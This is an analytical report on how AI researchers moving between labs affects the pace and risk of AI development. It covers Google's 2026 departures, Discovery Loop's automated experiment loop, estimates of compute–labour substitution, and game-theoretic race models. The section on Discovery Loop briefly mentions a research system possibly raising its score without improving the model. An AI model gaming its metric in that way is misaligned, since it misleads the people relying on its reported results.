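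Safe Superintelligence has said very little about its methods, but its founder, Ilya Sutskever, gave his general view of the field on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when developers could count on better results from more data and compute. He thinks the field has now returned to an age of research, with much bigger computers, because LLMs generalise far worse than people and another hundredfold increase in scale wouldn't fix this.

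Sutskever also said that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, which left the field with "more companies than ideas". This suggests that spreading researchers across more firms won't widen the search unless the new firms try something different. He also doubts that new ideas need the largest clusters. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, used at most 64 chips from 2017 in any experiment. In terms of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, he is betting that good researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, at least until they find something worth scaling up.

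### Does concentration narrow research?

Investors in new labs say that a few large companies would neglect unusual ideas. The most direct evidence comes from Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, who used 1.84 million preprints from before September 2020. They picked out the papers on AI and had an algorithm sort their abstracts into more than 500 topics. They then measured diversity in several ways. One measure adds up, over all pairs of different topics,

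(share of topic i) × (share of topic j) × (distance between them),

where topics are close together if they often appear in the same papers. If two topics are at distance 1 and each makes up half of a field, the sum is 0.5. If one makes up 90 per cent, it falls to 0.18.

Klinger and colleagues found that, on most measures, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. They also repeatedly drew 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, and the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning and the hardware for it, and worked less on other methods and on health and ethics.

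This only partly supports the investors' complaint, because the study compares companies with universities and other institutions, not a few companies with many. Klinger and colleagues also looked at 188 organisations separately, and found a statistically significant difference between companies and others in only 5 of 18 versions of the analysis. Organisations that published more papers covered a wider range of topics in all 18. A merged lab might therefore keep a broader programme than either of its parts, though perhaps a narrower one than the two together. Stanford, MIT and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations for their size, along with Google and Microsoft, although these individual estimates are very uncertain. This matters for new labs because so many of their founders come from these organisations.

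Competition can narrow research. Klinger and colleagues cite economic models in which rival firms all pursue whatever promises the quickest return, because none would capture the full benefit of keeping an alternative available. A monopoly would capture more of that benefit. By this reasoning, LeCun lost influence at Meta partly because Meta was racing OpenAI and Google, and one dominant lab might have been more patient with him. But a dominant lab could also have turned him down and left him with no comparably funded place to go.

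Newer studies show that the pull towards LLMs has strengthened. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that companies' share of the largest AI models had risen from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Movva and colleagues examined nearly 17,000 papers on LLMs and found that half of the lead authors in 2023 were new to the subject and came from other parts of computer science. They also found that Google and other large companies had begun to publish less. Later counts of papers will therefore miss much of what large labs try, and could make their research look narrower than it is.

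### Small teams and new ideas

A separate line of research suggests that small groups are better at changing direction. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each one by how later work cited it. If later papers cite a paper without also citing the sources it built on, it has probably replaced them, and it counts as disruptive. If they cite it along with its sources, it has developed an existing line of work. The score is

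D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later works that cite only the paper, b the number that cite both it and its sources, and c the number that cite only the sources. As teams grew from one person to 50, papers fell by 70 percentile points in the ranking by this score. Software projects fell by 50 points and patents by 30.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli have since argued that growing reference lists distort the score, and their reanalysis cast doubt on the link with team size. A more basic problem with applying the result to new labs is that the study's teams are groups of co-authors, and a large company can contain hundreds of them. The transformer, for example, was introduced in a paper by eight people working at Google. So the study supports giving small groups freedom, which a new lab does almost automatically and a large lab can do if its managers choose to. AMI, with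 $1.03 billion and offices on three continents, may not stay a small team for long.

### What LLM-based systems did in 2026

LeCun's claim has become harder to defend since he founded AMI. The ARC Prize Foundation's test ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by acting and watching what happens. This is close to what LeCun says LLMs cannot learn to do. People can solve all the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1 per cent. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

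The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. LeCun may be right that the model itself has no lasting memory, but ordinary software around it seems to make up for much of this lack, at least in games of this size.

The games, though, are grids with few objects, much simpler than a kitchen or a factory. The result is weak evidence about whether an LLM can control a robot arm, the kind of task on which JEPAs have their best results. LeCun hasn't changed his mind. In September, after GPT-6 Astra came out, the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as saying that LLMs were not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

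LeCun's position is hard to test, partly because "LLM" covers more than it used to. Today's leading systems start from text prediction, but developers then train them by reinforcement learning, give them images and let them use other software. If such a system reached human-level intelligence, LeCun could attribute that to the additions. His narrower claim, that predicting text alone isn't enough, is widely accepted and gives nobody a reason to leave a leading lab. Researchers would have a reason to leave if they believed his broader claim, that systems built on LLMs will stall, but the evidence from 2026 counts against it. That evidence doesn't rule out that another approach would reach human-level intelligence sooner or more cheaply.

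### How alternatives change the pace

A made-up example compares the delay to LLMs when researchers leave with the time saved if they find a faster path. Suppose LLMs would reach some milestone in ten years, and 5 per cent of the researchers working on them leave to work on an alternative that, if it succeeds, would reach the milestone in five. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, as in the earlier example of a lab that splits, LLM progress slows by 2.5 per cent and LLMs reach the milestone about three months later.

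| Chance that the alternative works | Change in the average arrival date |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 months later |
| 5% | No change |
| 10% | 3 months sooner |
| 20% | 9.5 months sooner |

So even a fairly small chance of success is enough to make up for the lost work. Less work is probably lost than in the example, because people like LeCun weren't working on LLMs anyway. The benefit may be smaller too. If the alternative saved one year instead of five, it would need about a 20 per cent chance of success to make up for the lost work.

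The leading labs could also adopt a successful idea. JEPA research is largely public, and a lab with more compute could combine it with an LLM soon after AMI showed that it worked. AMI would then have sped up AI progress without building a frontier model itself. This is the most plausible way for a new lab to have a large effect on the pace of AI, because it doesn't require the lab to keep its staff, raise tens of billions of dollars or stay ahead of companies that want to copy it.

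### Could a small team do it with little compute?

In that scenario the leading labs stay in front because they own the chips. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, disagrees. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a small group could take a future approach from unimpressive to superhuman with very little compute. He doesn't expect LLMs ever to get that far.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The genome is small, so the brain's basic learning method must be fairly simple, and this one design has been enough for people to invent farming, science and computers. He infers that there is a simple and much better learning method that researchers have yet to find. From his estimate of what the brain computes, he guesses that training a human-level system would take about one gaming graphics chip, or a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

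Byrnes also expects the final step to superhuman AI to be quick. An LLM becomes useful early because it imitates human text. A system that learns more as people do would lack that advantage and would look unimpressive for a long time. By the time it could do intellectual work that LLMs can't, Byrnes thinks, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. He estimates that reaching superhuman AI would then take 0 to 30 person-years of work, over no more than about two years. He doesn't know when any of this will start, but suggests 5 to 25 years.

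One commenter on the post argued that a weaker and less efficient version of any new method would come first, and that someone with a large cluster could make it useful well before the method could run on a gaming chip. He expected a much bigger system to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before a single chip was enough. If so, the owners of compute would get there first, and everyone else would have some warning. He added that LLMs also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took years to develop.

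Another commenter argued that because evolution improves things in small steps, each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it appeared, so researchers who rediscover the parts one at a time should also see gradual gains. A third person replied that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until they add the last piece. Byrnes answered that the early parts may well be useful, but for things that LLMs already do better, so few people would notice.

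Another objection is that several alternative designs for language models match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most progress comes from scale and that no far better method is waiting to be found. But all of these designs still learn by predicting text, so their results provide little evidence about methods that learn in another way.

Byrnes doesn't defend his compute estimate, though most of his argument depends on it. The first commenter's objection seems the strongest, since a lab with a working but inefficient method has every reason to use more chips at once instead of waiting for a better version. AMI's founders also raised a billion dollars, which they would have had less reason to do if they thought a gaming chip was enough. But small-scale experiments have become cheap. The same commenter estimated that a training run with about as much compute as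 a human brain uses in a lifetime costs around $200,000, and expected this to fall to about $30,000 within five years. AMI's whole funding round would pay for about 5,000 such runs at the current price.

Even a modest chance that Byrnes is right matters for coordinated restraint. He expects that once such a method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it, and limits based on compute would miss nearly all of them. An agreement that covered only LLMs might send money and researchers towards the alternatives. Byrnes complains that campaigns against LLMs already help people who want to replace them, because those people can present their work as safer. AMI describes its planned systems as "controllable and safe" in an announcement reproduced in The Express Tribune's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026). That may be true, since a planner with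 an explicit goal could be easier to direct than a chatbot, but AMI has not yet published a system that outsiders could use to check the claim.

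## Google's departures of 2026 and Discovery Loop

Google lost several of its most senior AI researchers in the summer of 2026. Some of them had led work on its main language models, unlike LeCun, who had little to do with Meta's. If losing a few exceptional people can slow a leading lab, the effect should be visible at Google. Four of the researchers who left founded Discovery Loop, a lab that aims to have AI systems do research under the direction of a small team. The case therefore also bears on how much such a team can do outside a large company.

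### The exits of June and August

On 5 August 2026 Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, announced that he was leaving after 27 years at Google to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Dean had been a technical co-lead of Gemini, Google's family of LLMs, and he and Ghemawat had built much of the software that lets Google spread one computing job over thousands of machines. The Indian Express (2026) describes Vinyals as a technical lead for Gemini and Le as the leader of AutoML-Zero, an earlier attempt to have software find machine-learning algorithms by itself.

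On the same day, Demis Hassabis gave up the day-to-day management of DeepMind, the lab he had co-founded. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to staff messages from him and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Pichai. A Google spokesperson said the two announcements were unconnected (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026)). Hassabis's move probably changed little in practice, because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day, as Peers points out in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*. Hassabis also stayed at Alphabet, so his move doesn't count as dispersal.

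Google had already lost Noam Shazeer, another co-lead of Gemini, to OpenAI in June, and John Jumper to Anthropic in the same week. Two of Jumper's colleagues on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, also went to Anthropic, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June over a contract that lets the American military use Gemini. Anyone who judges the departures only by their effect on the pace of AI would miss the safety expertise Google lost when he left.

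Google has had similar departures before. Eight people wrote its 2017 paper on the transformer, and all eight had left by 2023. Most founded companies, including Cohere and Character.AI, and one joined OpenAI. But OpenAI had built its first GPT model on the published design in 2018, about three years before it hired that author. The spillover that hurt Google most came from the published paper. Google also recovered, at least for a while. Nolan writes that Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, when seven of the eight authors were working elsewhere. Google had paid heavily to bring back the eighth, Shazeer, so the recovery doesn't show that such people are easy to replace.

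### Did the exits slow Google down?

In May 2026 Google promised to release its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June, but it never did. Any claim that departures were to blame has to fit the order of events.

| Date in 2026 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|
| May | Google promises Gemini 3.5 Pro for June | |
| 17 June | | Shazeer announces his move to OpenAI; Jumper leaves in the same week |
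| Late June | New training data fails to fix weak coding; Google misses its June date | |
| Mid-July | Google misses a second date | |
| Late July | Pre-training of Gemini 4 is under way | |
| 5 August | | Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le leave; Hassabis gives up daily management |
| September | Google drops Gemini 3.5 Pro and announces Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th | |
| Mid-October | Google releases Argon to developers and businesses | |
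| November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon | |

The August exits can't have caused delays that came before them. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the mistakes went back to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat while rivals improved at coding. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Google had set up a special team to catch up on coding, with co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved. So Google knew about the weakness at least two months before Shazeer left and four months before Dean did.

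People sometimes lose interest in a project before they resign, which complicates this a little. Jacobs and Dean mention in *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop* that the founders pitched the company to investors a few weeks before announcing it, so they were preparing to leave by July. That might have affected their last weeks of work at Google, but hardly Google's priorities a year earlier.

The June exits could have done some harm to work on Gemini 3.5 Pro. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) dates Shazeer's announcement to 17 June, about two weeks before the model's June deadline. Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Google then trained the model on more programming examples, found the result disappointing and restarted training. Losing a co-lead during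 this work probably made it harder. But Wallstreetcn's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱* also lists bureaucracy and a shortage of compute alongside the loss of talent, and no public evidence shows how much each contributed.

Falling behind may also have caused some of the exits. DeepMind employees told Nolan that people left partly because they were frustrated at being behind, though rivals' offers and the chance to own shares in a company about to go public also mattered. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time because the lab had to catch up. If falling behind causes labs to lose people, comparing labs would make departures look more damaging than they are.

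Gemini 4 is a better but imperfect test. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported in July that Google was already working on its most ambitious pre-training run. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of training an LLM. Dean and Vinyals were still at Google then, so Argon probably benefited from their work.

Google did well soon after they left. In Google's own comparison, Argon led outright on 12 of 18 benchmarks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on three and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on two (The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). Companies choose which benchmarks they publish, so independent rankings are more useful. Google's best model was tenth on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at the start of September, according to Shao, and Neon was third in November (Google's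 *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Artificial Analysis revised the index in between, which may account for some of the change, but Google was clearly close to the frontier again.

This makes it unlikely that the exits did Google severe short-term damage. They may still have slowed Google, since nobody knows how good Neon would have been if Dean's group had stayed. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks (The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*), too short a time to plan and train a new generation from scratch. The first real test of the exits' effect will be a model that Google designs entirely without Dean's group.

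Much of what senior researchers produce also stays when they leave. Google still has Dean's and Ghemawat's software, the Gemini code and the records of past experiments, but it loses their judgement about future problems and their ability to attract good colleagues. Those losses would appear slowly, so a few months of releases may not show their full extent.

In early September Google was arguably no longer a leading lab, and an agreement on joint restraint among the developers then at the frontier might have left it out. But Google had the chips and staff to return to the frontier, and did so within weeks. An agreement would therefore have to include firms that can catch up quickly, even if their current models are behind.

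### Discovery Loop's method

Discovery Loop wants to automate what Dean calls the experimental loop, in which an AI system proposes an experiment, runs it, evaluates the result, learns from it and starts again. The company began with machine-learning research and is the first user of its own systems. It wants to apply the method later to other fields, such as chip design and drug discovery.

Suppose, for example, that the aim is to train a language model with less compute. The system suggests a different order for the training text, writes the code, trains a small model and measures how well that model predicts text it has not seen. If the score improves, the system keeps the change and looks for another that might work well with it. Otherwise it records the failure and tries something else. People choose the aim and the measure of success, and occasionally check that the system hasn't found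 a way to raise the score without improving the model.

The method suits machine learning because the experiments run on computers and many results are easy to score. A drug experiment may take weeks in a laboratory and years of trials in patients. The loop would help people choose which drug experiments to run but couldn't make them any faster.

Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop* describes systems that run thousands of experiments in parallel, where human researchers would run them one after another. Radical co-led Discovery Loop's first funding round, so the piece is partly promotional. Running experiments in parallel saves time, but it needs more chips at once and gives the system fewer chances to learn between experiments. A system that runs 1,000 experiments in ten rounds of 100 can use earlier results to plan nine of those rounds. If it runs all 1,000 at once, it has no earlier results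 to use, and many of the experiments may test ideas that an early failure would have ruled out.

A loop that runs on small models also has to find improvements that carry over to big ones. Some changes that help a small model do nothing for a model thousands of times larger. People who have trained frontier models are better at guessing which results will carry over, so their teams can learn more from each small experiment. This may be the most valuable knowledge that Dean, Vinyals and Le took with them.

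Other firms have similar plans. Richard Socher, the chief executive of the search company You.com, was raising money in January 2026 for a start-up that would also try to automate research, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). Google said long-running loops of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, had helped refine Gemini 3.8 Flash. That model came out four weeks after Dean's group left. Discovery Loop therefore probably duplicates some of the work its founders' former colleagues are doing, though it may try ideas that Google would not.

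### Its first four months

On 2 December 2026 Discovery Loop announced that it had raised $1.2 billion, had 43 people and had completed more than 5,000 improvement loops (CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*). The funding comes to about $28 million per person. The company did not disclose its valuation. In September it had reportedly discussed raising money at a $50 billion valuation, weeks after seeking $1 billion at around $10 billion (Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*).

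The number of loops is hard to interpret. Over the 119 days since the launch, it averages about 42 a day, or roughly one per current employee. A loop might be a ten-minute code change or a long training run, and the company hasn't published how many produced a lasting improvement.

Dean also claimed that, by "several metrics", each person at the company was at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows. Infobae notes that he gave no data. The figure could reflect good automation, but also unusually able recruits, a lack of meetings or a measure such as lines of code. If it were right, 43 people would do the work of at least 430 elsewhere, but a leading lab employs more people than that and can give them agents too. Google claims that teams using Argon in its own coding tool submitted over 35 per cent more code written by agents (The News International's *Google’s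 flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*). That figure is also unverified, and it measures the amount of code rather than research progress.

Dean's team also spent part of its first weeks building a version-control system, a distributed file system and a scheduler for its servers, Infobae reports. Google already has all these tools, and Ghemawat had helped design its distributed file system more than twenty years earlier. The duplication may have wasted little effort, because people who have built something once can usually build it again faster, and a system designed for agents might work better than one designed for thousands of engineers.

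Alphabet has invested in Discovery Loop, so it profits if the company succeeds. The Indian Express reports that Google also agreed to provide cloud computing power for one year, so the researchers who left Google still use at least some of its machines. Pichai said that the two companies would collaborate on a research framework for machine-learning systems, which would give Google a way to learn from people it no longer employs.

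Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which means it is legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Dean has said that its founders might put the good of society before its financial interest. This legal form would make it easier for them to defend slowing down for safety reasons to investors, but wouldn't require them to slow down. Google's role as the company's cloud supplier could matter more while it lasts, because a cloud provider can limit how much compute a customer gets. If developers agreed to limit the pace of automated research, Google could hold Discovery Loop to the same limit, unless Discovery Loop bought its chips elsewhere.

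### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

How far a group like Dean's can get depends on whether researchers can replace compute, on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, 2.58 and roughly zero, disagree. Both come from a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F(K, L) = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

F is a lab's effective research effort, and K and L are again its research compute and labour. The weight on compute, γ, is between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity. As σ approaches 0, the scarcer input alone determines the amount of research. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

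They estimated σ from how labs responded to prices. A lab that wants to keep costs down will use more compute per employee when chips get cheaper relative to wages. The size of that response reveals σ:

ln(K / L) = σ · ln(w / r) + constant,

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 2.58, the lab will use about six times as much compute per person (2^2.58). If σ is 0, the ratio won't change. Using raw compute for K gave them the 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

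In the second version they replaced K with the number of experiments near frontier size that a lab could run:

E = x · (research compute / training compute of the frontier model).

Here x measures how well results from small experiments carry over to large models. If a lab has enough research compute for one full-size run but can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the lab can do 1,000 useful experiments. This version produced the estimate near zero, with a standard error of 0.18.

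Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first version, but if that version were right, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. They also assume a fixed ratio between research and training compute, which in the second version makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same for every firm and year. It's very hard to measure how people substitute for experiments when that number never varies. The headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and the formula treats all staff as equally good.

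No study from 2026 has replaced these estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes them as inconclusive, and Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute to study only how AI labour might replace human labour.

A hypothetical example shows how much the answer matters. In it, a tenth of a lab's researchers leave for a new lab with one hundredth of the old lab's compute. People and compute have equal weight (γ = 0.5), and the old lab's research effort before the departures is set to 1.

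| Assumption | Old lab afterwards | New lab |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 2.58 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| σ near 0, old lab had just enough people for its compute | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| σ near 0, old lab had 50% more people than its compute could occupy | 1.00 | 0.01 |

If researchers can substitute for chips, total effort hardly changes, and whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the two labs share results or try different ideas. If they can't, and the old lab had no people to spare, the move wastes most of the leavers' work. If the old lab was instead short of chips, it loses nothing, because the researchers who left were waiting for compute. If the new lab has a tenth of the old lab's people and investors give it a tenth of the old lab's compute, it does a tenth of the old lab's work under any of these assumptions.

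Google's year resembles the last row in some respects. Shao relays a Wall Street Journal report that the small Flash models took less compute to modify, so several research teams could test different approaches in parallel, while changes to the larger Pro models took more resources. Google released four Flash models in 106 days and no 3.5 Pro. That fits the idea that researchers can do a lot with small experiments but run short of compute at frontier size. It is only weak evidence, because Google also had commercial reasons to favour Flash, and its early neglect of coding had nothing to do with substitution.

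The formula leaves out the quality of decisions, which matters most for departures like these. When a lab has enough compute for only three full-size experiments, choosing the right three is very important. A shortage of compute can therefore make an exceptional researcher more valuable, even if it makes an extra average one useless. The four founders of Discovery Loop are too few to matter in a calculation based on headcount, so if their exit slows Google, it will be because Google lost their judgement.

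### What AI agents change

AI agents can already write code, start training runs and summarise results. Tadepalli treats research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do, and assumes that the human-only share shrinks as AI improves. Until that share reaches zero, the people who do those tasks can delay the rest of the research.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with 80 spent coding and running experiments and 20 spent deciding what to try and what the results mean. If agents cut the 80 hours to 4, the project takes 24 hours and is about four times as fast. Deciding now takes up 83 per cent of the time, so making the agents even faster will barely help. A few people with excellent judgement then become more valuable because each can direct far more work, while people who mostly wrote code become less valuable.

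Discovery Loop's small team makes most sense if AI models are weak at coming up with new ideas to try. Vinyals told Wired that current models were not "super strong at" this, according to The Indian Express. If that remains true for several years, a new lab with great researchers and moderate compute could compete with much larger organisations on some problems, and the spread of researchers across firms would affect the pace of AI more than headcounts suggest.

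The picture changes if agents also learn to decide what to try. Whitfill and Wu then count a lab's labour as

L = H + (A · K_inf) / c,

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf the compute for running agents, A the quality of the lab's algorithms and c the compute that one agent needs. The second term is the number of agents the lab can run, each as good as a human researcher. Take a new lab with 43 people and chips for 1,000 agents, and a leading lab with 3,000 people and chips for 100,000. The leading lab starts with about 70 times as many people. Once agents count, it has about 99 times as much labour, close to the 100-fold difference in chips. Compute has become a way to buy labour, so it no longer matters much where the human researchers work.

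But more labour may not help much if experiments limit progress. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even an unlimited number of agents would only double the research effort of a lab that began with people and compute in balance. Whitfill and Wu conclude that when σ is below 1, better software alone sets off runaway progress only if each advance makes the next one easier to find. Human researchers could then set it off without any AI labour, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

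*TasteVal* (2026) tries to measure how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human experts. It expresses this skill, which researchers call taste, as a compute multiplier, so that better choices count as extra compute. It then puts its estimate of how fast taste improves into existing forecasting models to predict when research by AI would sustain itself, with each improvement helping to produce the next so that progress doesn't fade.

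In one of these models, the result depends on how much output rises when researchers get better. If AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to humans, progress sustains itself when this return is above about 0.21, almost regardless of how a lab divides its spending between experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues, who developed the model, put the return between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their range is above the threshold. If a third of the spending still goes to humans, only returns in the upper half of the range are high enough. If experiments also take more than about 30 per cent of spending, no return in the range is high enough.

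These thresholds are rough because they depend on a simple model and a new way of measuring taste, but they suggest that the last human tasks matter a great deal. A lab that has automated almost everything may still depend on a few people for its pace, which gives rivals a strong reason to hire them away. Once agents can do those tasks too, a departure slows the lab very little. Some researchers seem to expect this. Axios found that some think the time in which their expertise still earns a premium is running out, which gives them a reason to found a company or accept a rival's offer now.

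## Models of how the number of competing labs changes speed and risk

Researchers can't observe how AI development would have gone with one more or one fewer competing lab, so they have built formal models of AI races in which they can change the number of competitors and hold everything else fixed. In most of these models, adding a competitor makes the race more dangerous, but in some it makes the competitors more careful. Applying the models to AI researchers changing firms requires understanding why the results differ.

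### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

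The maximum µ reflects how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.5, even the most capable team will lose to an unskilled one that drops all precautions, unless it cuts its own too. If µ is 4, skill decides most races. The teams also have some enmity e towards each other. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

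Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own safety level. Suppose that there are n teams and that none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, it makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

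s = µ / (e·n),

with a maximum of 1. In a larger field each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1, so stronger teams take more care. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the two best teams matter. The leader settles on a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, because at that level the runner-up no longer gains by taking more risk to overtake it. With e at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

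| What a team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two once µ, the importance of capability, is above about 3.8. The difference is small, and the risk is already low by then.

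Leading AI labs are probably closest to the bottom row, since they publish test scores and their staff know people at rival labs. In that case, a new firm matters only if it becomes one of the two best. If e is 0.5 and three labs have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, the leader is 0.2 ahead, so its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. A fourth lab with a capability of 0.4 doesn't change that chance, but one with 0.85 raises it to 90 per cent.

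The same formula suggests that researchers can make a race more dangerous without founding a new lab. If the runner-up in this example hires people who raise its capability from 0.7 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent, even though there are still three labs. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability. So staff who told a new employer how advanced their old lab was might add to the danger even if they revealed nothing about its methods.

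The model is very simple. Each team chooses its safety level only once, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two firms that can see each other stop. The risk of disaster also depends only on how careful the winner is, so a losing lab's carelessness does no harm in the model.

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every version, and sharing the prize is one way to lower it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a pledge by developers to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. If firms donate a share τ of the prize, and a donation has enmity d in their eyes (0 if they like it as much as their own profit), their enmity shrinks by the factor

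(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

When three firms know each other's capabilities, with e = 1 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. It falls to 57 per cent if they pledge half the prize to causes with d = 0.2. Bova and colleagues found that firms would often gain from such a pledge, most of all when the race is dangerous, provided that it takes effect only once every competitor has signed.

Shareholdings between AI companies might work in a similar way, though Bova and colleagues don't model them. Google, for example, is an investor in Anthropic, so it would lose less if Anthropic won than if an unrelated rival did.

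### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm, whichever one causes it.

When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to doom when it arrives.

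Up to a critical number of firms, reaching AGI is worth it on average for the firm that gets there. Above that number the firms still race, even though AGI now has a negative expected value for them. This sounds irrational, but a made-up example shows why it isn't. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, doom costs every firm 200, and the chance of doom is 40 per cent. The winner can expect

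0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.

A firm that drops out while a rival carries on has an expected payoff of −80, because it would suffer in a catastrophe but can't win the prize. If it stays in the race with an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is −50. Each firm therefore prefers to race, although both would be better off if neither did, with a payoff of 0. An article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, suggests that this may be why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while they invest billions. A rule that binds every firm would relieve the pressure on them to keep up.

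More compute and other resources per firm always bring AGI forward. When the number of firms is below the critical number, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety. Above that number, extra resources make doom more likely, so restricting them helps.

Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. A merged lab would still hold more power, which is the drawback Forethought stressed. The three researchers also see some merit in a public AI project that puts safety first, which could make private firms more cautious too.

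These results depend on how the firms compete, as one of the three had shown a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studied players who compete by taking an unsafe activity further, without knowing the level at which it would threaten everyone's survival. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. All players end up at the same level of activity, and the most reckless one alone determines which levels are possible. If AI races work like this, who runs the labs matters more than how many there are. But having more labs could still be dangerous if it made it more likely that one of them had an unusually reckless leader.

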